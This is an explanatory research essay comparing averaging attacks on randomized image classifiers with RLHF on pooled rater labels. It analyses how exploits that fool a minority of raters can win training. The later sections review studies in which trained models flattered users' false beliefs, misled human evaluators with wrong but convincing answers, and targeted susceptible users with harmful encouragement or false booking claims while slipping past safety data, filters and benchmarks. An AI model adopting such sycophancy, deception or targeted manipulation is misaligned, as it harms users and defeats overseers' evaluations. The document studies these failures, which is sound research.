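In this example, noise never raises accuracy under attack. It makes the classifier wrong on some inputs before any attack. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which leaves those inputs out, so noise appears to help until the classifier adapts to it. They acknowledge that this sort of robustness comes from errors the defense introduces.

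They saw the same trade-off with real photographs. They applied up to six random BaRT transformations to the photographs before a network classified them, then trained the network on transformed images. This training raised accuracy without an attack above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Many earlier defenses had too little randomness for attacks to need averaging within each step. The team reran attacks on five of them with one random draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time, because many small steps average out the noise by themselves. With stronger noise, averaging within each step raised one attack's success rate from 34.8% to 40.3% for the same amount of computation.

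Noise can still hinder an attacker who has few queries and doesn't know how the defense transforms its inputs. Gao and colleagues suggest a more lasting protection, in which each random draw uses different evidence, such as separate frequency bands of a sound recording. An attacker would then have to corrupt all the bands to succeed reliably.

In some noise-based defenses, most of the measured robustness does not depend on randomness. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in three of them and found that two stayed about as robust as before. The third, a diffusion purifier, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating among three patterns also gave 88%. Lucas and colleagues credit most of the robustness to the purifier's cleaning step. However, their attack may have been too weak to establish this, since Yuezhang and Wei's later attack on a purifier with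 fixed noise left far less accuracy. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for making noise-based classifiers deterministic while retaining their performance.

### What a failed attempt has to cost

Randomness protects a classifier when its members have separate weaknesses, the draw stays hidden until the attacker has chosen an alteration, and the attacker either has few tries or is penalized for failures. Let s again be the share of draws that the attacker's best alteration fools. If a success is worth 1 and a failure has a penalty of c, the average value of a try is s − (1 − s)c, so attacking is worthwhile only when c is below s/(1 − s).

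With two equally likely members that have separate weaknesses, an attempt succeeds with probability s = 1/2, so deterring the attack requires that the attacker lose as much from a failure as it gains from a success. With ten such members, s = 1/10, and a loss one ninth as large as the gain is enough. The threshold is the same if the attacker keeps trying until the first success, because the expected number of failures before it is (1 − s)/s. If failures carry no penalty, every alteration that sometimes works is worth trying, and only a limit on the number of tries can stop the attacker. If one alteration fools every member, or the attacker knows in advance which member will be drawn, the attack never fails and the penalty for failure is irrelevant.

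## Which average of the raters does training maximize?

Expectation over transformation works because the gradient from one random draw of the classifier is correct on average. Preference labels have the same property. When a developer sends a pair of responses to a randomly chosen rater, that rater's choice is a random draw from the population's choices, even if nobody else rates the pair.

### One label as one draw

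Suppose rater j chooses response y over y′ with probability P_j, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the same person may choose differently on another day. Let ℓ be 1 if the rater chooses y and 0 otherwise. If the developer picks the rater at random, the expected label is

E[ℓ] = E_j[P_j] = P

where P is the population's preference probability, meaning the chance that a random person on a random occasion prefers y. A single label is a very rough estimate of P, but it has no bias in either direction.

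The Bradley-Terry loss preserves this property. If the reward model gives y a lead of d = r(y) − r(y′), the loss on one label is

−ℓ · log σ(d) − (1 − ℓ) · log σ(−d)

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − ℓ. The average of this derivative over raters is σ(d) − P. Training on single labels therefore pushes d, on average, exactly as it would if the developer had polled the entire population about the pair, and the push stops when σ(d) = P. One label does the work of one sampled transformation in the attack on a classifier.

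A developer can estimate the raters' average preference accurately with only one label per pair, because the reward model scores all responses with the same parameters and so combines labels from different pairs. Suppose a developer collects one label on each of 10,000 pairs, and the responses in each pair differ only in that one recommends checking a recent source. If 60% of people like this advice, about 6,000 labels will favour it, give or take 50, and the reward model will learn to add about 0.4 points for it.

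This depends on random assignment. Shapira and colleagues discuss a case that violates it, where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Such a rater shares any misconception in the prompt, so their labels may favour agreement more than independent raters' labels would. They conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, but did not test it. The number of raters also matters, because 10,000 labels from 20 raters still average the lasting differences between raters over only 20 people.

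### Average win probability

With only two responses, the reward model can match P exactly. With more, it usually cannot, because a single set of scores rarely reproduces every pairwise probability in a mixed population. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise it reaches. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives as input. They prove that the learned scores then rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of winning a comparison:

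Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)]

Here z is an alternative response drawn at random from those the developer uses for comparisons. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives candidates points based on their place in each voter's ranking.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score must be zero. For response y, this means that the errors σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) average to zero over its rivals, so

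Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Under the penalized objective, training multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda count. Without a penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest count, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for direct preference optimization, so skipping the reward model does not change which average training maximizes.

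### How small gains outvote large losses

Average win probability can differ sharply from average utility. Suppose 60% of raters gain 3 units from response A compared with response B, and 40% lose 10. Each rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using his or her own utilities. The pooled probability of choosing A is

0.6 · σ(3) + 0.4 · σ(−10) = 0.6 · 0.953 + 0.4 · 0.00005 ≈ 0.57

but the average utility of A relative to B is

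0.6 · 3 − 0.4 · 10 = −2.2

The reward model scores A 0.29 points higher than the other response. If the starting model produces the two responses equally often and τ is 0.5, the optimized policy produces A 64% of the time. A policy optimized for average utility with the same penalty would produce A about 1% of the time.

A rater who loses 3 units from A already chooses B 95% of the time and can't exceed 100%, so a larger loss can barely affect the labels. Only the size of the minority's loss varies in the table.

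| Loss to the 40% | Average utility of A | Pooled probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 59% |
| 10 | −2.2 | 57% |
| 100 | −38.2 | 57% |

However much the others lose, A wins as long as at least 52.5% of raters gain 3 units from it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

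They also show that a response's Borda count is the average, over raters, of its percentile in each rater's own ordering of the alternatives. If a rater considers a response the worst of a hundred, that rater adds almost nothing to its count, whether the response is slightly annoying or disastrous. They point out that this can also be an advantage, since a system that gave full weight to intensity would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

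Less consistent raters can better convey the strength of their preferences. If everyone's choices were ten times less sensitive to differences in utility, the pooled probability of choosing A would be 0.6 · σ(0.3) + 0.4 · σ(−1), or about 45%, and B would win. The logistic function is nearly straight close to zero, so a larger loss in that range still produces noticeably more votes against A. Label flips unrelated to how strongly a rater feels don't help in this way, because they only pull every probability towards 50%.

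Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgments of each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and treat the disagreement as noise. In the example, a vote among 101 raters would favour A about 93% of the time, and A's lead would grow from 0.29 points to about 2.5. With enough voters per pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many rivals it beats by majority. Coyne argues that a single yes-or-no label suits cases where disagreement is noise, such as when raters stand in for the developers, and that the share of votes is better for estimating a community's standards.

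### When the ranking is right, and when nobody can tell

Borda count can also disagree with majority rule, as another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response a has utility 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Response b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and response c has utility 2 for everyone. Each rater always chooses the response with higher utility for them. Response a has the highest average utility and beats both b and c with 60% of the vote. But b beats c with 90%, which gives b a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for a. Training would therefore favour b, which almost everyone finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

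Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the ranking does match average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one. Ordinary mistakes may roughly meet these conditions. They fail when a response pleases most people and badly harms a few, because the deviations are much larger for that response than for the other responses.

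In general, no analysis of the same labels can fix this. Suppose half of the raters gain 3 units from a response and half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average is a loss of 1. If all raters pick what they prefer, both populations split evenly and their labels are indistinguishable. More labels of this kind would not help, but collecting more than one from each identifiable rater can, because the combination reveals something about that person's preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

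Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility can be lost. They divide the best attainable average utility by the trained policy's average utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When each person gives one comparison and β is large, no method can guarantee a ratio much below β/2. Ordinary RLHF's ratio can be about twice that without a limit on divergence from the starting model, and its worst case can grow exponentially in β with a limit. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so a typical one may lose far less.

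Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory on a synthetic problem in which each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone, while those above were worth 2a to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed Borda count and departed from average utility. The theorem implies that an option that divides the raters and is worth 0.9 on average ranks level with one worth 0.4 to everyone.

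Their test on language was less specific. They trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on labels for helpfulness, labels for harmlessness, or both, and compared the scores each model gave to safe and harmful responses to 187 jailbreak prompts. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher on 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This shows that pooling the two criteria mattered, but many ways of averaging them would also have given an intermediate figure.

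### The average depends on the comparisons

The Borda count also depends on which rivals the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater:

| Response | Utility to type 1 | Utility to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the other two responses share the rest equally, the second ranks highest when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first ranks highest when the third makes up 4%. The ranking changes even though nobody's preferences have, and unlimited labels would not remove the effect. The first two responses are almost tied in Borda count here, so the switch would matter only under strong optimization.

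They found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated utilities for three political groupings. The third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Moderately changing how rivals were sampled also changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

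This problem is hard to avoid with language models, because they produce many near-copies of some answers and few of others. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies can change the scores of unrelated responses. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. To use it, developers must decide how to measure closeness.

The shared parameters that let single labels combine can also make the model's scores depart from the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with fixed features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the model fits all comparisons with the same few parameters, so other comparisons can outweigh the unanimous one. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy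 later found a way to reweight the loss that restores agreement with unanimous preferences.

### The two settings compared

| | Averaging attack on a randomized classifier | Training on pooled preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | The classifier's random draw on each query | Which rater gets the pair, and that rater's state at the time |
| What the optimizer observes | Usually a gradient for each draw | A reward model's score, learned from one choice per label |
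| Objective | Average classification error | Average learned score, which ranks responses by Borda count, minus a divergence penalty |
| Limit on change | A small budget for each image | A penalty on the policy's overall divergence from the starting model |
| Number of tries | As many draws as computing power allows | A fixed set of labels, but as many reward-model scores as computing power allows |

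Both objectives are fixed averages over random judges, so an optimizer can increase them without predicting any one judge. Either average can also miss the real goal. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that average loss can be a poor guide to how many draws of the classifier an alteration fools. Similarly, Borda count can be a poor guide to how much people gain or lose.

The two settings are less alike in how they limit change. An attacker on an image classifier must stay close to one particular picture. The divergence penalty depends on how rarely the starting model gives a response, regardless of how much that response differs from its usual ones. Making a one-in-a-million response the policy's only answer requires a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. The policy can therefore adopt an entirely different argument or tone if the starting model occasionally produced it.

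### Where the parallel fails

Training can't compute a gradient through a human rater. A label doesn't include the reason for the rater's choice, so it provides much less information about the rater's weaknesses than a gradient provides about a classifier's.

The policy also trains against a learned reward model rather than directly against the raters. Once fitted, the model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so the raters' unpredictability no longer hinders the optimizer. Its errors are also fixed, so averaging cannot remove them, just as averaging could not correct the imitation networks in the first attack on the Barrage of Random Transforms. An inaccurate reward model may hide some of the raters' real weaknesses and add new ones.

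These errors matter more as the policy changes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that voters choose among separate candidates, while a language model's possible responses form a vast structured space and the model changes as data comes in. A developer who never collects new labels has to score the new model's responses using judgments of the old model's, whereas an attacker can keep sampling the classifier on the altered image.

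Finally, an attack succeeds only when the classifier gives a wrong label, but raters often approve of a response because it is good. Training for approval can therefore improve responses while also increasing the errors that raters share in judging them.

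## Can an exploit that fools only some raters raise average approval?

Training on pairs of responses favours the one that wins more than half of the labels, no matter which raters supply them. A response can win a majority of labels because most raters mildly prefer it, or because a minority strongly prefers it and the rest are nearly indifferent. An exploit can therefore succeed even if it does not fool most raters.

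Shapira and colleagues give an example of a prompt that invites such an exploit. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. One answer agrees and invents a mechanism, while the other explains that muscle can't turn into fat. Raters who share the misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. We call these raters susceptible because the exploit raises their approval. We assume for now that the model can't tell which rater will judge its answer.

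### The share of raters an exploit needs

Let s be the share of susceptible raters. They choose the exploit over the honest answer with probability p₁, and everyone else chooses it with probability p₀. The exploit's chance of winning a label from a random rater is

s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p₀

and the exploit pays when this exceeds one half. If p₀ is below one half and p₁ is above it, rearranging gives

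s > (0.5 − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose susceptible raters choose the exploit 95% of the time and the others choose it 40% of the time. The exploit then wins most labels if more than 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%, of raters are susceptible. If 30% are susceptible, it wins 0.285 + 0.28 = 56.5% of labels. It would lose 70 to 30 if each rater instead cast one vote for the answer they usually prefer.

The table gives the susceptible share that an exploit needs for other values.

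| How often the other raters choose the exploit (p₀) | Share needed if p₁ = 0.95 | Share needed if p₁ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | any |
| 45% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 33% |
| 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 50% | 69% |

An exploit that fools only one rater in a thousand still gains a tiny advantage if the other raters are indifferent to it. If the others nearly always reject it, the exploit has to fool at least half of the raters to gain an advantage.

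An exploit gains little from becoming more persuasive to the raters it already fools. Even if they chose it every time, the threshold in the example would only fall from 18% to 17%. But if the exploit became slightly less objectionable to everyone else, so that they chose it 45% of the time instead of 40%, the threshold would fall to 10%. Training therefore favours exploits that the remaining raters overlook.

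Fewer of the remaining raters may also resist the exploit than you would expect from their choosing it 40% of the time on average. Three quarters of them might know nothing about muscle and choose at random, while the other quarter know the answer and choose the exploit only 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but only that last quarter, 17.5% of all raters, work against the exploit.

An attacker on a randomized classifier faces the same trade-off. An attack that succeeds with probability s is worthwhile when the loss from a failure is less than s/(1 − s) times the gain from a success. In the example, the exploit's chances are 45 points above an even split with each susceptible rater and 10 points below it with each of the others. The ratio of loss to gain is 10/45, or 0.22, well below the threshold of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

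Several exploits that would each fail alone can also succeed together. Suppose three exploits each work on a different 15% of raters, with the same probabilities as before. Each wins only 48.25% of labels by itself. If their effects on the Bradley-Terry scale add up, an answer containing all three wins 52.8%, because 45% of raters find something in it that strongly appeals to them. Training would favor this combination only if the labeled data included such answers, because a reward model trained on each exploit separately would have learned to penalize all three.

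### When the panel differs from the population

In practice, an exploit's success depends on the share of susceptible people among the raters a developer hires. An exploit that works on 15% of the population falls short of the 18% threshold, but a random panel of 20 has a 35% chance of including at least four susceptible raters, which is enough to raise the panel's average approval. Collecting more labels from such a panel would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

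Part of a panel can also decide its verdict in real data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the most inconsistent raters from data collected for RLHF. This reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent raters are not necessarily susceptible to any exploit, but their inconsistencies leaned in one direction, so they did not cancel out.

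### How optimization enlarges a small lead

If an exploit wins 56.5% of labels, an accurate reward model scores answers that contain it ln(0.565/0.435), or 0.26 points, higher than answers that don't. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers contain the exploit and the answers are otherwise equally good. The table shows how often the optimized policy uses the exploit as τ, the penalty for diverging from the starting model, decreases.

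| Penalty τ | Share of answers with the exploit |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

Shapira and colleagues' rule for which behaviours become more frequent, their covariance theorem, also gives the size of the change. For a behaviour that each response either has or lacks, the theorem takes the form

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

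Here p is the behaviour's frequency in the starting model, m₁ is the average weight e^(r/τ) among responses with the behaviour, m₀ is the average among the rest, and Z is the average over all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model shows the behaviour half the time.

When optimization is weak, e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the change is roughly p(1 − p)/τ times the difference between the two groups' mean scores. The direction of the change then depends only on which group has the higher mean. In the example, with τ at 0.5, this approximation gives a rise of 4.7 points, while the exact rise is 5.8.

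Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. If the answers are otherwise equal, keeping the highest-scoring of ten selects the exploit 65% of the time, and would do so even if the exploit's lead were a hundredth as large. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a small lead determines the selection less often.

Under stronger optimization, comparing mean scores can wrongly predict whether agreement with the user will rise or fall. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which half of a model's answers agree with the user, and each of these scores 1. The other half are honest answers that mostly score 0, but one in twenty is excellent and scores 3, so their mean is only 0.15. With τ at 1, agreement rises from 50% of answers to 58%. With stronger optimization, at τ = 0.5, it falls to 26% because the few excellent honest answers get most of the weight.

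### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that an exploit can usually beat honest answers without having a higher mean score. They average the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the population, this average equals the difference in mean scores. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few pairs with P near 0 can outweigh many with P slightly above 1/2.

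Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are smooth and beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are clumsy and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But the smooth ones score 0.41 points above the correcting answers and the clumsy ones score 4.60 below, so agreeing answers average 0.09 points less than correcting ones. Very weak optimization would therefore make the model agree less often.

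This offers little protection in practice, because somewhat stronger optimization drops the clumsy answers and makes the smooth ones more common. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, agreement in this example becomes more frequent once τ falls below about 10, and reaches 67% at τ = 0.5.

A population that mixes susceptible and resistant raters usually doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and then even the average log-odds can wrongly predict which behaviour gets the higher mean score. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the learned mean score is 0.07 higher for correction. They also prove that the prediction is right if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the misfit. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points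 on average, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee that agreement has the higher mean score.

### Agreement with false beliefs in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favour sycophantic answers. They tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. The researchers got agreeing answers by instructing a language model to support the user, and correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first.

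Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts overall, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged an earlier answer. Results were similar for three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The experiment did not cover the much larger reward models that developers of commercial systems often use.

The best-of-n test made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. It used a separate model that was not instructed to agree or correct. After PPO training, the same model was also more sycophantic across all prompts than it had been before.

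The instructions may have affected the answers' tone as well as their content. Supportive answers may sound more encouraging or hedge less, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model also gives only one number per answer, so a small lead could reflect a mild preference among most raters or a strong one among a few.

### Wen and colleagues' test with human evaluators

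Individual people's judgments can help distinguish these possibilities. Wen and colleagues trained models in three ways and had people judge answers from before and after training. For questions about long passages, they used either the general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes or a task-specific one that imitated earlier human judgments of arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

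| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 76% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 71% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 90% |

The programming models learned to write wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's own three to five tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

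Wen and colleagues compiled the last column to check whether a few easily fooled evaluators had produced the result. The average rise per evaluator was statistically significant in all three cases, though barely for the ten programmers (p = 0.049). A few easily fooled evaluators therefore can't explain the effect.

However, the column doesn't measure what share of evaluators are susceptible. An evaluator unaffected by the training would still show a higher error rate by chance up to half the time. The 76% figure could mean that about half of the evaluators became much worse and the rest did not change, or that nearly everyone became slightly worse. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed 10 of the 45 people they first hired for the question task, mainly for very low accuracy and especially for agreeing blindly with the model. A less carefully selected panel might contain more susceptible raters.

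### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and argue that faults in it caused much of the effect. In the question task, the reward models scored each argument without the passage it was about, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The trained policy could hardly learn to be correct, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise its score.

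They reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). When they went back to the missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the original decline also depended on Llama 2 or the original prompts.

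Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three setups. The code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect in that task. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

According to their account, Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional, because hurried human judges also work with incomplete information. That is a reasonable defense of a reward model that can't check the passage, but it doesn't explain why the policy couldn't read the passage either.

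The criticism doesn't change the finding that the trained models misled most of the people who judged them, but it casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models. An exploit has to win more approval than the honest answers the policy can give, and a policy that can't find the right answer has no good honest answers. With the full passage, a correct answer can quote real evidence, which gives raters who check a reason to reject the exploit. This lowers p₀ and raises the share of susceptible raters that the exploit needs. That share matters much less once a model can recognize susceptible people, because even an exploit that works on 2% of users can then raise average approval.

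## What changes when the model can tell which rater it faces?

Randomizing a classifier protects it only while the attacker doesn't know the outcome of the draw. Similarly, a model that can tell which rater will judge its answer can give each one an answer they will score highly.

The prompt usually contains no information about paid raters who judge stored answers. But chatbot users reveal a lot about themselves when they describe their problems and react to earlier answers, and they sometimes use products that keep notes on them. If developers train on these users' reactions, the model can learn about its rater from the conversation.

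### One answer for each rater

Let P_j(y) be the probability that rater j prefers response y to a typical honest answer. A model that can't tell raters apart has to choose one response for all of them, so its average approval is at most

max_y E_j[P_j(y)]

A model that recognizes each rater can reach

E_j[max_y P_j(y)]

The second figure is never lower than the first, because the best response for a given rater does at least as well with that rater as any single response chosen for all raters. The two figures are equal only if one response is best for practically all raters.

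Suppose 2% of raters are susceptible to an exploit and choose it over an honest answer 95% of the time, while the others choose it 40% of the time. An honest answer wins half of its comparisons with other honest answers.

| Who sees the exploit | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Everyone | 0.02 · 0.95 + 0.98 · 0.40 | 0.411 |
| Only susceptible raters | 0.02 · 0.95 + 0.98 · 0.50 | 0.509 |

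The exploit fails when every rater sees it, because only 2% are susceptible, far below the 18% threshold for these probabilities. If the model shows it only to those raters, the other 98% can't vote against it, and the gain over honesty is s · (p₁ − 0.5), which is positive however small s is.

Imperfect recognition can be enough. If the model uses the exploit whenever it notices a cue, the 18% threshold applies to the people who show the cue instead of the whole population. If 2% of the population is susceptible, the cue has to be about 11 times as common among susceptible people as among the rest to meet that threshold. A cue shown by 60% of susceptible people and 3% of the others would be enough, although 71% of the people who received the exploit would not be susceptible.

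In theory, even a gain of 0.9 percentage points can affect training substantially, because the penalized objective has a separate solution for each prompt, which makes the pressure towards the exploit as strong for rare users as for common ones. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers contain the exploit, τ is 0.5, and an accurate reward model sees the same cues as the policy.

| | Exploit shown to susceptible users | Exploit shown to others | Overall |
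|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After, without cues | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| After, with clear cues | 98% | 5% | 7% |

When cues clearly identify the rater, training makes the model use the exploit less often overall but almost always with the raters on whom it works. A test of overall frequency would therefore show an improvement. In practice, rare kinds of raters supply few training examples, so a model might not learn to treat them differently.

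### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training finds such a policy. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. One language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and others played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10.

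The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a verdict of good or bad on each response, not a comparison between two. *KTO* (2024) defines an implied reward for each response,

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

which is positive if the model now gives the response more often than the starting model did. The method compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the starting model overall. With the default weights, training tries to increase σ(β(r − z₀)) for good responses and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for bad ones, where β sets how quickly the effect levels off. If the model makes good responses likelier by a crude change that affects everything, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain. The model has to learn what sets the good responses apart.

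Williams and colleagues repeated this in rounds. In each round, the current model held new conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and one pass of KTO on these produced the model for the next round. They built four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
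| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool consistently failed, and users who took the harmful action had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. They meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

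### When only 2% of users are susceptible

The researchers then made only some of the users in therapy talk susceptible. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other users appropriate advice. The effect hardly weakened as the susceptible share fell, which fits the calculation for separate prompts.

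These profiles made recognition easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had the "gullible" users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. In another version, users had no profiles and their opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

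The hardest version gave both groups identical openings, so the model could learn who was susceptible only from later replies. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, a ratio of less than 4. The worked example requires a ratio of 11 when 2% of users are susceptible. If the same rates held at 2%, only about 7% of the users who received harmful answers would be susceptible. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on how common susceptible users are, since a model unsure about a user does best by acting on the odds that the user is susceptible. Their 2% result is therefore strong evidence about rare users with revealing profiles, but much weaker evidence about rare users who reveal little.

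When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, a trained model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive that user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### Why safeguards and benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk.

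They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before they could serve as positive examples. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In booking assistance, the filtered model stopped lying about bookings and instead cast doubt on whether the user should book at all. The filter often missed this, even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones. Filtering changes which exploits training can reward, so the model may move to those the filter misses.

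Standard tests barely detected the changes. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% had, the scores were indistinguishable from the original's. The added safety data improved some scores but didn't fix the behaviour in therapy conversations.

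Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Here training created the rule without anyone planting it, and the trigger was a description of a susceptible user. General benchmarks contain few such descriptions. Testing on the training conversations would expose the more obvious cases, but outside evaluators usually don't have those conversations.

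### Raters the model can't see

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to game than users because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can't target one annotator's weakness, so it can learn only exploits that work on average across all of them. In the worked example, the exploit again wins 41.1% of comparisons and loses to honesty.

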